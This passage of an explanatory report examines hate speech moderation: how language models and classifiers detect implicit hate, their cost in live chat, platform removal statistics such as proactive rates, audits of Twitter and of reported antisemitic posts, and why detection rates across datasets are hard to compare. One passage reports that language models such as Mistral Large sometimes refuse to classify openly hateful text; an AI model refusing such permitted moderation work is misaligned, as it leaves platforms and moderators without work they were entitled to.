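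The older methods did worse overall. A toxicity classifier flagged 39% to 62% of the harmless sentences, and its AUC was never above 64%. The large Qwen3Guard had a higher AUC than the classifier in ten of the eleven languages, all except Hindi in Latin letters. For most languages, the language model therefore gives platforms better trade-offs between catching hate and flagging harmless sentences, though they still have to choose one.

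A policy that allows counter-speech and reclaimed slurs may reduce false alarms, but may also make the model more lenient towards everything, as largely happened with ShieldGemma. Platforms should therefore test each prompt change on both hateful and harmless messages.

### Cost and delay in live chat

A forum post can be held for several seconds while it is checked, but a live-chat reply that appears six seconds late may no longer make sense. Wang and colleagues measured the average time needed to judge an SBIC message.

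| Method | Language model calls per message | Time per message |
|---|---|---|
| Two small classifiers | none | 0.03–0.05 seconds |
| Their combined system | about 0.7 | 1.84 seconds |
| DuPL, a system that debates possible hateful meanings | 2.47 | 6.40 seconds |

Each call to GPT-4 took roughly 2.6 seconds, including the round trip to an outside service. Newer models, or a model run on the platform's own computers, may be much faster. Still, as the table illustrates, methods that reason through several steps tend to be the slowest.

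A busy chat also needs many calls at once. If viewers sent 20 messages a second and each call took 2.6 seconds, about 52 calls would be in progress at any moment. More computers could handle that volume but would not shorten the wait for each message.

Much of the cost comes from processing the same instructions for every message. A prompt like the one for Twitch uses about 500 words of instructions to classify a chat message of perhaps ten words. Some services can store the processed instructions and reuse them, which reduces the cost. Adding labelled examples makes the prompt even longer, which is partly why Fasching and Lelkes left them out.

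Running a cheap classifier first and sending only the doubtful messages to a language model can save money. This works badly if the classifier relies on slurs, because it will pass most implicit hate with high confidence instead of sending it to the language model. Wang and colleagues avoid this by training the first stage to recognise what information a message requires. That stage chose the right category for 81% of SBIC messages and 85% of those in the Implicit Hate Corpus, so some difficult messages still went to the simple classifier.

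A small guard model may be a better compromise for live chat. The smallest Qwen3Guard has only 0.6 billion parameters and missed 15% of the English implicit hate in Sabadin and colleagues' test. But it also flagged 41% of the difficult harmless sentences, so a streamer would need moderators to check its decisions. A site could also publish messages immediately and remove the hateful ones a few seconds later, but some viewers would read them first.

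Language models sometimes refuse to process openly hateful text, as Mistral Large did with slurs. A platform therefore has to decide in advance whether to publish, hold or block a message that the model refuses to classify. Holding it seems safest, since refusals are most likely when the message contains obvious abuse.

### The Oversight Board's 2026 consultation

In 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, sought public comments on using language models in moderation. CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* in October. The group accepts that these models could review more content, explain decisions to users and leave human moderators more time for difficult cases, but it is concerned about coded language, and about jokes and disclaimers that make hateful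 posts seem harmless.

One of its examples is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The text on the video consists of the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust and an emoji whose name sounds like "Jews". A system that read only the text would have little information to judge the post by, while one that also processed the video could recognise Hitler and the camp. Most of the tests described above used text alone, so they give little evidence of how well models handle posts like this.

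CyberWell also asks whether models will apply the same rules to comments, usernames and audio, and to accounts with large followings. Even if a model classifies each message fairly, a platform can still act on the same result differently when the account is popular.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board calls on Meta to publish its test results and show how its models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Miss rates and false positive rates for each language would be especially useful, because an average dominated by English could hide a model's failure to catch most implicit hate in Arabic.

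## What platforms remove in practice

Even with a good filter, much hate can stay online, because the platform still decides what to do with each flagged post. Platforms' published statistics rarely show what share of the hate they remove.

### Four figures that are easy to confuse

Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts on a platform in a month. The filter flags 20,000 of them, but the platform removes only 4,800 of those, perhaps because it has too few moderators to check the rest. Users report 800 hateful posts that the filter missed, and the platform removes 200 of them.

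| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 20,000 flagged out of 100,000 hateful | 20% |
| Removal rate | 5,000 removed out of 100,000 hateful | 5% |
| Removal rate after a user report | 200 removed out of 800 reported | 25% |
| Proactive rate | 4,800 found before a report out of 5,000 removed | 96% |

This platform can truthfully announce a proactive rate of 96% while 95% of the hate stays online, because the rate covers only removed posts.

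The proactive rate can also rise when moderation gets worse. If the platform ignored every user report, its proactive rate would rise to 100%, although it would remove less hate. If it removed all 800 reported posts, the rate would fall to about 86%. If its filter mistakenly deleted 5,000 harmless posts before anyone reported them, the rate would rise to 98%, because the calculation includes posts removed by mistake.

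TikTok reported a proactive rate of 96.3% for late 2025. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok Publishes First Report on EU Hate Speech Removal* and Social Media Today correctly describe this as a share of the content that TikTok removed. But Dominican Republic Post's *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, describes it as a share of "all hate speech", which would make it a very high detection rate. TikTok could report the same figure whether it removed most of the hate speech on its platform or very little of it.

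Facebook removed about 5% of hate speech in 2021, according to leaked documents cited by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*. That figure was the only available benchmark for a large platform until their own audit of Twitter.

### How much hate Twitter removed

To measure a removal rate, researchers need a sample of all the hate on a platform, including posts that no filter flagged and no user reported. Tonneau and colleagues could draw such a sample because another team had collected every public tweet from a single day in September 2022, about 375 million including retweets. That team collected each tweet roughly ten minutes after it appeared.

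The researchers drew 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages, and native speakers found 706 hateful tweets among the 240,000. They also sampled tweets from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, and tweets with likes, replies or shares, which brought the total to 540,000. In February 2023, five months after the tweets were posted, the researchers used Twitter's data service to check which were still available.

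A tweet counted as removed if it had been deleted or Twitter had suspended its author. Of the hateful tweets, 20.4% had been removed: 8.6% came from accounts Twitter had suspended, and 11.8% had been deleted. The data service does not record whether Twitter or the author deleted a tweet, so Twitter itself removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets.

| Language | Hateful tweets in the sample | Removed | Suspended: users who posted hate | Suspended: other users |
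|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 76 | 22% | 12% | 27% |
| English | 58 | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| French | 181 | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| German | 74 | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% | 17% | 5% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% | 5% | 10% |
| All eight | 706 | 20% | 8% | 8% |

The differences between languages are weak evidence that Twitter neglected some of them. The 9% removal rate for Portuguese is three of 32 tweets, and the researchers' test could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 percentage points or more. The same applies to the country samples, where the removal rate ranged from 8% in Nigeria (four of 51 tweets) to 19% in India.

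Tweets disappear for many reasons, so the researchers also compared hateful tweets with neutral ones. After adjusting for language and features such as whether a tweet was a reply, they found that hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be gone, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 5.6 points. With more detailed adjustments, the difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for sexual content. These larger differences show that Twitter could act against content it wanted off the site.

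Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hateful tweets were no more likely to be removed than other tweets. That is roughly right, but account suspensions varied more by language. In French, German, Indonesian and Spanish, Twitter was about two to three times as likely to suspend users who had posted hate as other users, though the numbers are small. In Arabic and Turkish, it was less likely to suspend users who had posted hate. The very high suspension rate among other Arabic users may largely reflect action against spam, which would hide a modest effect of hate in the overall average.

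#### Severity, attention and target group

Twitter promised stricter action against more serious violations in its policy. The researchers found 60 tweets with explicit threats or calls for violence, and these were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. With only 60 examples, they could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points. Still, some extreme tweets were online after five months, including one that called for the eradication of indigenous people.

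Tweets that all three annotators had independently labelled as hateful were gone about as often (20.4%) as those only one had labelled hateful (21.3%), so doubtful labels don't explain the low removal rate.

Twitter also did not seem to focus on removing the most widely seen hate. In the language samples, hateful tweets with more early engagement (likes, replies and shares) were less likely to be removed. The country samples showed no clear link. The researchers also looked for signs that Twitter had hidden violent hate from feeds instead of deleting it, which should have lowered its engagement, but they found none.

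The audit gives no removal rates by target group, so it cannot show whether the unequal detection found in tests of filters leads to unequal removal. Hate in the samples most often concerned race, ethnicity or national origin, followed by gender. A sample of 706 would also leave few examples for smaller groups. If a group had 50 tweets and a removal rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

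#### The first ten minutes and the change of owner

Twitter may have deleted some hate before the researchers collected the tweets. To check, they searched the whole day's tweets for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all members of a group. Only five of the 90 matches were genuine calls for violence. Twitter therefore had not blocked every such phrase immediately, but the search could not count similar tweets it had already removed, so the true removal rate could be somewhat higher than 20%.

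Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, about a month after the tweets appeared, and the new management reinstated many suspended accounts. This barely affected the results, because only 31 of the nearly 400,000 authors in the data were known to have been reinstated, and none of their sampled tweets were hateful. The audit's age is a bigger limitation, since it covers one day of tweets on a platform that has since changed its name, owner and moderation staff.

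### What a larger team of moderators could achieve

Tonneau and colleagues estimate that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets that day in the eight languages. To find out whether Twitter could have removed more, they simulated a system in which a filter ranks tweets and moderators read those at the top. The share of tweets that moderators can read is

*p* = *M* × *r* × *h* / (*k* × *V*),

where *M* is the number of moderators, *r* the tweets each reads in an hour, *h* the hours in a working day, *k* the number of moderators who check each tweet, and *V* the number of tweets posted that day. The researchers assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight hours and three checks per tweet. A thousand moderators could then review about 267,000 tweets a day, or less than 0.3% of the roughly 98 million posted in the eight languages.

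The order in which moderators see tweets matters a great deal when they can review so few. The simulation multiplied each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of its engagement, so that moderators would first see hate that was spreading. About two thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of all engagement with hate, so a team can prevent much of the exposure without finding most of the tweets.

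Twitter reported how many moderators it had for six of the languages in 2023, and the researchers assumed that 31% of the moderators' work concerned hate. On average, a team of that size would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. It would have reduced this engagement meaningfully in English, French and German but barely in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

Reaching 80% would take far more people. The table shows the cost for all eight languages as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

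| Goal | Three checks per tweet, 100 tweets an hour | One check per tweet, 200 tweets an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 21,665 moderators, 7.9% of revenue | 3,611 moderators, 1.3% of revenue |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 moderators, 16.6% of revenue | 4,442 moderators, 2.8% of revenue |

The paper now puts the cost of the first goal at 7.9% of revenue, up from 2.9% in an earlier version. The change affects the argument that better moderation would cost less than the fines for neglecting it. The new estimate is above the maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, 6% of worldwide turnover, but below the 10% maximum under Britain's Online Safety Act. However, neither law requires a platform to moderate Arabic tweets worldwide. Moderation would cost 1.3% of revenue for English alone and 0.8% for French and German together.

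The simulation probably overestimates what each moderator would achieve, because it assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read. It also uses engagement from the first ten minutes both to choose the tweets and to measure the exposure prevented. A real team could not prevent engagement that had already happened, so the benefit would depend on catching tweets that continued to spread. However, the simulation uses three checks per tweet, more than platforms usually make, which inflates the cost.

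A system of this kind also misses the kinds of hate that its filter misses. Perspective was the best filter available for all eight languages, and much implicit hate would probably score too low on it to reach a moderator. The researchers did not simulate implicit and explicit hate separately, but the benefit would probably be greater for groups whose attackers use slurs.

### Tests with reported posts

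Outside groups can no longer easily obtain all of a platform's posts from a single day, so most recent tests start with hateful posts that people have found. Testers report the posts and later check whether they are still online. These tests leave out any hate that the platform removed before testers could find it, so they measure how well the platform removes hate it first missed but do not measure how much it removes overall.

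The largest recent test of this kind on antisemitism is *Flagged and Failed*, published by the World Jewish Congress in August 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging*, Jewish community members across Europe used a dedicated app between February 2025 and April 2026 to submit posts they considered antisemitic and record whether they had reported each one to the platform. In May 2026, the Congress checked the 754 valid entries, which came from six platforms, and found that 613 (81.3%) were still online.

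The platforms had removed 19.5% of the posts that users had reported and 18.2% of the others, according to Israel National News (2026). The World Jewish Congress concludes that reporting made virtually no difference. However, users had reported 76% of the 259 Facebook posts, and Facebook removed only 13.9% of the 259. Judging by the overall percentages, these reported Facebook posts, about 197 in total, made up roughly two thirds of all the reported posts in the test. Reporting could therefore have helped on other platforms without raising the overall removal rate much.

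TikTok removed 70.6% of the posts that users had reported and 64.4% of all its posts, so it must have removed less than 64.4% of unreported posts. This suggests that reporting a post makes its removal more likely, but a fair test would take similar posts on the same platform and choose at random which to report.

Some of the posts may also have been allowed under the platforms' rules. The World Jewish Congress used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which covers some comparisons of Israeli policy with Nazism. Platforms had removed none of the 28 posts that made such comparisons. Incitement to violence is a much clearer violation, yet platforms removed just under 35% of it.

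#### Reporting the same comment twice

A Danish test provides better evidence that how people report a post matters. For *Tech-giganternes manglende moderation af antisemitisk indhold* (2026), AKVAH, the unit that records antisemitic incidents for Denmark's Jewish community, created new profiles on Facebook and TikTok. Between August and December 2025, its staff searched the public Facebook pages of Danish politicians, news media and commentators and reported 116 antisemitic comments. Facebook removed 27 (23%).

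Users can report a comment as a breach of Meta's rules or as illegal content. Facebook removed 10 of the 94 comments AKVAH reported as breaches of the rules (11%) and 17 of the 36 it reported as illegal (47%). Severity probably explains part of the gap, since AKVAH used the legal route for comments it thought might break Danish criminal law. But AKVAH reported 14 comments both ways. Facebook first left all 14 up as acceptable under its rules, then removed nine of them when AKVAH reported them as illegal, because of either the legal route or the second review.

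Reporting a comment through the legal route takes 16 clicks, compared with eight for an ordinary report, and Facebook asks the user to name the law the comment breaks. Facebook replied to legal reports in under 24 hours on average and to ordinary ones in about a week.

AKVAH classed 84% of the 116 Facebook comments as explicit, so coded language cannot explain most of what Facebook left up. Better recognition of implicit hate would not help much if moderators also reject reports of explicit hate. AKVAH reported another 118 items to TikTok, which removed fewer than half of them.

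#### Why the results vary so much

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* reports a much higher removal rate than either of these tests. The group collected 307 antisemitic posts made with AI between January 2025 and February 2026, and platforms removed 63.5% of them. The rate was 88.2% on TikTok, 67% on Meta's platforms, 28.1% on YouTube and 20% on X. CyberWell warns that the overall rate is unusually high, partly because the sample contained more violent content and fewer posts from X than usual. The posts that stayed online were typically implicit and used jokes, stereotypes or labels such as "#satire".

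In an older test that more closely resembles the recent Danish one, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported 714 antisemitic posts on five platforms in 2021. Its report *Failure to Protect* found that the companies failed to act on 84% of the posts, and that Facebook failed to act on 89% of those on its own platform.

| Test | Posts | How testers chose them | Removed or acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
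| World Jewish Congress, 2025–26 | 754 on six platforms | Community members submitted posts they considered antisemitic | 19% |
| AKVAH, 2025 | 116 on Facebook | Staff searched comments on public Danish pages | 23% |
| CyberWell, 2025–26 | 307 on several platforms | Staff collected and checked AI-made posts | 63.5% |
| CCDH, 2021 | 714 on five platforms | Researchers collected posts with anti-Jewish hatred | 16% |

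The table cannot show whether platforms have improved since 2021, because the mix of posts and the time allowed before checking can easily affect removal rates more than a change in moderation does. For example, TikTok's removal rate ranges from under half in the Danish test to 88% in CyberWell's, even though the two tests covered overlapping periods.

Tests also differ in what they count as action. For *Online Antisemitism*, a 2024 test by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), staff reported posts first from ordinary accounts and later as a trusted flagger, an organisation whose reports a platform treats as expert. X mostly limited the visibility of posts instead of removing them, so the ADL gave it half credit. X would have received almost no credit if the test had counted only deletions.

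### Monitoring under the EU code

The tests above cover only antisemitism, so they cannot be used to compare target groups. The EU's monitoring of its voluntary code on illegal hate speech covers more groups. According to INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), 22 organisations collected more than 2,000 cases between 3 November and 12 December 2025. The organisations included the Roma organisation Romea, the LGBT federation ILGA, the Spanish disability organisation CERMI, and AKVAH.

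These organisations looked for content they believed broke national laws against hate speech and reported it through the platforms' legal channels. *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that platforms removed 60.6% of it. That is a higher rate than in the tests by the World Jewish Congress and AKVAH, perhaps because experts selected illegal content and reported it through legal channels. In the Danish test, Facebook also removed a larger share of comments when they were reported as illegal (47%) than when they were reported the ordinary way (11%).

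The 60.6% figure combines all target groups, so it does not show whether platforms treat hate against Roma or disabled people differently from antisemitism. Even separate rates for each group would be hard to compare, because each organisation chose its own cases. One might report only direct threats, while another might include stereotypes.

The monitoring mainly tested how quickly platforms review reports, not whether they remove the posts. The European Commission found that the platforms kept their promise to review at least half of the reports within 24 hours. Every platform tested except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classified them as errors. Many of these were apparently disputed or classified as errors because the organisations had used the wrong reporting channel. If the platforms were right about some of these cases, the removal rate for valid reports could have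 been higher than 60.6%.

Szczepanski describes the result as a slight decline from about 64% in 2022. The Commission changed the method substantially and warns against comparing the results with earlier rounds, so the drop is not good evidence that moderation got worse. Some of the organisations involved criticise the exercise themselves. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how they began by collecting data for the Commission and later developed ways to support their own criticisms.

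### What Meta's 2025 changes did to its figures

In January 2025, Meta said that its moderation had gone "too far" and was removing too much harmless content. It relaxed its restrictions on hate speech, as Mor and Shany note in *Something Old, Something New*, and relied less on its own searches for violations and more on user reports.

According to the Al Jazeera article in Dominican Republic Post, Meta removed 5.8 million hateful posts from Facebook and 7.4 million from Instagram in the last quarter of 2024. A year later, it removed 1.3 million from each, a drop of about 80% overall. The drop alone does not show whether users posted less hate, Meta's rules covered less of it, or Meta found less of what its rules still covered.

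When a platform changes its rules, every rate based on the number of violations changes meaning. Suppose users write the same 1,000 hateful posts before and after a change. The old rules forbid all of them, the new rules forbid only 600, and the number Meta removes falls from 200 to 150. The share of violating posts that Meta removes then rises from 20% to 25%, even though it removes fewer hateful posts.

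| | Before the change | After, by the new rules | After, by the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Removed | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Removal rate | 20% | 25% | 15% |

The platform now removes a larger share of what its rules count as hate and has 40% less of it, but users find more of the posts still online than before.

Meta's looser rules make one of its recent statements hard to interpret. In November 2026, Meta said that the prevalence of hateful conduct violations on its platforms "has remained consistent" since 2025 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*). If Meta's comparison starts after the rules changed, it counts nothing that the new rules allow. If it starts earlier, a steady prevalence would suggest that hate as Meta previously defined it had become more common.

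The effect on figures for antisemitism may be smaller. Meta says it has kept all its protections specific to antisemitism, and the rules that AKVAH consulted in late 2025 still prohibited Holocaust denial and claims that Jews control financial, political or media institutions. For groups whose protection Meta reduced, figures from before and after January 2025 measure different things. To compare them, researchers would have to judge posts from both periods by the same rules.

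Removal figures also leave out what a platform promotes. Harrison Dupré reports that the Nexus Project, an antisemitism research group, opened new Instagram accounts and used them to watch a series of antisemitic videos. In less than an hour, one account's feed was almost entirely antisemitic. Meta disputes the group's report, but Harrison Dupré got similar results with a separate test account. A platform could remove half its hateful posts and still expose users to more hate if it recommended the rest widely.

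If Meta searches less for hate and relies more on users to report it, its proactive rate should fall, but a lower rate would not by itself show that Meta removes less hate. How Meta handles reports then matters much more, because a post that its filters no longer look for will stay up unless someone reports it and a moderator agrees. AKVAH tested Facebook's handling of reports in the second half of 2025, after the change, and Facebook rejected 89% of AKVAH's reports under the ordinary rules.

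## Why detection rates from different datasets are hard to compare

In the Twitch audit, AutoMod's disability filter caught 10.6% of the hate against disabled people, the lowest rate of the four filters, but it ranks highest if the same results are averaged differently.

### The disability filter on three test sets

The disability filter caught 22.4% of the 219 hateful posts that Shukla and colleagues sent it from SBIC, 44.2% of 561 entries from DynaHate and 2.9% of 2,814 statements from ToxiGen. Pooling counts every message equally, so ToxiGen, with 78% of the messages, dominates the result:

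(219 × 22.4% + 561 × 44.2% + 2,814 × 2.9%) / 3,594 ≈ 10.5%.

Rounding probably explains the small difference from the published 10.6%. The other filters had a different mix of messages. For example, only 29% of the misogyny messages came from ToxiGen, where every filter did badly. The last column below weights each test set at one third.

| Filter | Messages from ToxiGen | Pooled detection rate | Detection rate with equal weights |
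|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 78% | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| Misogyny | 29% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 57% | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 37% | 17.5% | 21.0% |

Weighting the test sets equally keeps a filter from scoring badly just because ToxiGen has many statements about its group. But equal weights are not the right weights for Twitch, because nobody knows how much of the hate in its chat resembles each test set. If ToxiGen's weight rises above about 62%, with the rest split evenly, the sex, sexuality and gender filter overtakes the disability filter.

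Reweighting also can't correct for wrong labels or for differences between a test set's entries about different groups. The disability filter has the highest detection rate on DynaHate, the third highest on SBIC and the lowest on ToxiGen. DynaHate's entries about disabled people may, for example, contain more slurs than its entries about women.

Nor does reweighting make a small sample larger. For the 219 SBIC posts, the 95% margin of error is

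1.96 × √(0.224 × 0.776 / 219) ≈ 5.5 percentage points,

so the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 28%. The misogyny filter caught 27.3% on SBIC, and the gap between the two filters is small enough to be chance. With equal weights, the disability filter leads the sex, sexuality and gender filter by 2.2 points, with a margin of about 3.2, so the data cannot show which is better.

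Small samples make extreme detection rates more likely, though they do not bias the rates upward or downward. The groups with the fewest examples will therefore tend to appear at the top or bottom of a ranking, even if a filter detects hate against all groups equally well.

### Keyword searches and random samples

Collecting posts by keyword usually raises the detection rate, because the search terms are often the same words that trigger filters. The Implicit Hate Corpus excludes posts with slurs, which lowers the rate.

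Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) show in *GENDIS* how much a keyword search can change a sample. They collected 3,200 YouTube comments from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria: 1,500 found by keyword, 1,500 drawn at random and 200 that contained none of the keywords. Annotators decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether it did so negatively, positively or neutrally.

About 66% of the comments found by keyword search referred to gender, compared with 24% to 35% of the random ones, depending on the country. Of the random comments about gender on which the annotators agreed, 18% were negative. The published totals imply a figure of about 58% for the rest of the dataset, nearly all of which came from the keyword search. "Negative" includes restrictive ideas about how women should behave, so it is broader than hate.

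Collecting comments by keyword can also lower the measured detection rate. Koch and colleagues took at most 20 comments per keyword, which gives rare insults almost as much weight as common ones. A filter that recognised only the common insults would do worse on such a sample than on everyday comments.

### HATEDAY: 240,000 random tweets

A random sample avoids these problems, but very few of its posts are hateful. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). All 240,000 tweets were posted on 21 September 2022.

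Three annotators labelled every tweet, after training on practice posts until their chance-corrected agreement reached 0.7. All three chose the same label for 93.4% of the tweets, but this figure is high partly because the great majority were neutral. The share of hateful tweets, 0.7% on average, ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

The study tested popular open classifiers, Perspective's "identity attack" score, and two small language models. Average precision fell from 87.2% on HateCheck's template sentences to 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets, but results differed greatly between languages. The table shows Perspective's results for the seven of the study's languages that Perspective supports.

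| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% ± 6.0 |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% ± 6.2 |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% ± 4.4 |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% ± 6.9 |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | not available | 11.1% ± 5.9 |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% ± 5.6 |
| English | 52.9% or 58.9% (the paper gives both) | 95.1% | 10.1% ± 3.5 |

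Perspective seems to work about equally well in English and French on HateCheck, but on random tweets its average precision is almost four times as high in French as in English.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate how well filters work in practice. This is true for a platform that wants to know how many of its flags will be correct. But the three averages are not on the same scale, because random scores get a higher average on a dataset with a larger share of hate. About 69% of the sentences in the English HateCheck are hateful, so random scores would get roughly 69% there, compared with 0.7% on the tweets. The 87.2% on HateCheck is therefore about 1.3 times what chance would give, while the 9.4% on the tweets is about 13 times.

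The filters can detect most hate despite their low average precision. If moderators read the 10% of tweets that the best available filter scored highest, they would detect 70% to 90% of the hate in most samples, though only 40% in Turkish. The false positive rate would be about 10%, because almost all tweets are harmless. If moderators read only the top 1%, they would detect 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples.

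The study is weaker evidence about language models. The team asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful, without defining "hateful", and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. That allows only four scores, too few to rank 20,000 tweets well. Both models also date from 2024 and have just 8 billion parameters.

Some samples contained very few hateful tweets. The Kenyan sample had 31, so a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

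### Which targets the filters missed most

Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if it did not score in the top 1% of its sample. Attacks on political groups made up a larger share of missed hate than of all hate in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender did so in seven. Religious hate made up a smaller share of missed hate than of all hate in 10 samples, and racial hate did so in eight.

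The result for politics is fairly convincing, but seven out of 12 is close to what chance would produce. The shares must also add up to 100%, so if political hate makes up more of the misses, some other kinds must make up less, even if the filter is no better at detecting them. *HATEDAY* provides almost no evidence about attacks on disabled people, which were so rare that the paper grouped them with attacks based on caste, age, occupation and class.

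The finding about politics also depends on what the researchers counted as hate, which included political attacks such as a German tweet calling the Greens vermin. Political attacks made up 66% of the hate in the German sample and none of it in the Arabic sample. A filter that follows a typical platform's rules should let many of these attacks through.

Suppose that in both Arabic and German, a filter catches 60% of the hate that a platform forbids and 20% of attacks on political groups. A test counts both as hate, but attacks on political groups make up 66% of the German hate examples and none of the Arabic ones. The filter's detection rate is then 60% in Arabic and 34% in German (0.34 × 60% + 0.66 × 20%), even though it detects forbidden hate equally well in both languages.

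*HATEDAY* suggests a different explanation, that public training data contain too little political hate. It compares the targets of existing datasets with those in its own. The closer the match in a language or country, the better the filters performed (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of training data made no significant difference. With only 12 languages and countries, this is suggestive at best. India had by far the highest prevalence of hate and the highest average precision. Average precision tends to rise with prevalence, which could explain part of the correlation.

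### What counts as hate

A broad definition of hate speech usually lowers the detection rate, because it adds borderline messages that a filter's makers may not have meant it to catch. A filter also has an advantage if it was trained on the same definition the annotators used. On the Nigerian tweets in *HATEDAY*, an open model built for Nigeria had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. Tonneau and colleagues based their annotation instructions partly on those used for that model's training data, and think this may explain its lead. Its exposure to Nigerian English probably helped too.

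Many dataset makers do not clearly define hate speech. Rizwan and colleagues reviewed 38 papers and found that only 66% gave a clear definition and only 16% had checked their definition against national law.

Liartis and colleagues found the existing labels in a French and an English dataset unusable for testing their own system. The French dataset contained many posts that were aggressive but not hateful by their definition. In the English dataset, many tweets that clearly demeaned a group were labelled as not hateful. A filter that correctly flagged those tweets would appear to raise false alarms.

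Changing the definition of hate speech in a language model's prompt can also change the detection rate, but not in a predictable direction. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, the trait under attack and whether hate can be implicit. They combined these into new definitions and tested them on three small open models. More detailed definitions reduced misses in some cases and false alarms in others, depending on the model and dataset.

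In Dragomir's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, for example, two small open models classified the same 3,728 HateCheck sentences under seven definitions of hate speech. The table below shows four of them. Each cell gives the share of hateful sentences missed, then the share of harmless ones flagged.

| Definition in the prompt | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
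|---|---|---|
| Basic: explicit abuse of a protected group | 3% / 43% | 5% / 31% |
| Restrictive: explicit support for harm or exclusion | 7% / 36% | 7% / 23% |
| Modelled on Reddit's policy | 6% / 32% | 3% / 28% |
| Modelled on Croatian criminal law | 2% / 47% | 18% / 21% |

Llama flagged more sentences under the Croatian definition of hate speech than under any other, while Qwen flagged its fewest under that definition. Llama's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% across the definitions, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the change in how many sentences it flagged.

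Dragomir kept HateCheck's original labels for every definition. The Croatian law covers public incitement to violence or hatred, and a sentence that is only contemptuous might not qualify, so some of Qwen's 18% may be correct decisions.

### Who labels the messages

Strict annotators also usually lower a filter's detection rate. Suppose one panel labels 300 of 1,000 comments as hateful, and a filter catches 180 of them, or 60%. A stricter panel labels those 300 and another 60 borderline comments as hateful, and the filter catches 12 of the additional 60. The filter's detection rate drops to 53% (192 of 360), although it flags the same comments as before.

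Filters have more trouble with borderline messages. In *HATEDAY*, tweets on which the three annotators disagreed made up a significantly larger share of the missed hate than of all hate. Keeping only messages on which all annotators agree therefore tends to raise the detection rate. Hartmann and colleagues kept only such messages for their overall results on ToxiGen and Civil Comments.

Shukla and colleagues used two standards for selecting offensive posts in the same audit. AutoMod's overall detection rate of 19% on SBIC covers only posts that every annotator had found offensive. For the rates of the four separate filters, including 22.4% for disability, the team required an average offensiveness score of only 0.5 out of 1.

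Agreement between annotators also varies by country. When Koch and colleagues asked annotators whether comments referred to gender, chance-corrected agreement was about 0.8 in India and Kenya but 0.54 in Nigeria. The Nigerian annotators reached no majority on the tone of 19% of the comments about gender, compared with 1% in India and 3% in Kenya. One example was the phrase "man must hustle", which can be a plain description or a demand on men. The researchers left such comments out when they tested models on tone, which removed far more of the difficult cases from the Nigerian test than from the Indian one.

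#### How annotators' identities affect what they would remove

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, studied whether people from different groups want different comments removed. They analysed ratings by 16,221 Americans of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with about five ratings per comment. They compared people who had rated the same comment and adjusted for age, education and political affiliation.

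| Respondents | Estimated probability of wanting a comment removed |
|---|---|
| Men | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.33 |
| Not lesbian, gay or bisexual | 0.31 |
| Lesbian, gay or bisexual | 0.33 |
| Hispanic | 0.33 |
| Black | 0.35 |
| Asian | 0.39 |

White respondents wanted fewer removals than the other racial groups. Women rated the comments no more toxic than men did, and Asian respondents rated them no more toxic than white respondents did, but women and Asian respondents more often wanted them removed. A dataset that asks "Is this toxic?" may therefore produce different labels from one that asks "Should a platform remove this?", even with the same annotators.

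The gaps of two or three points for gender and sexual orientation are small. Many of the comments were chosen because they were likely to be toxic and to divide opinion, so the groups would probably agree more on ordinary comments.

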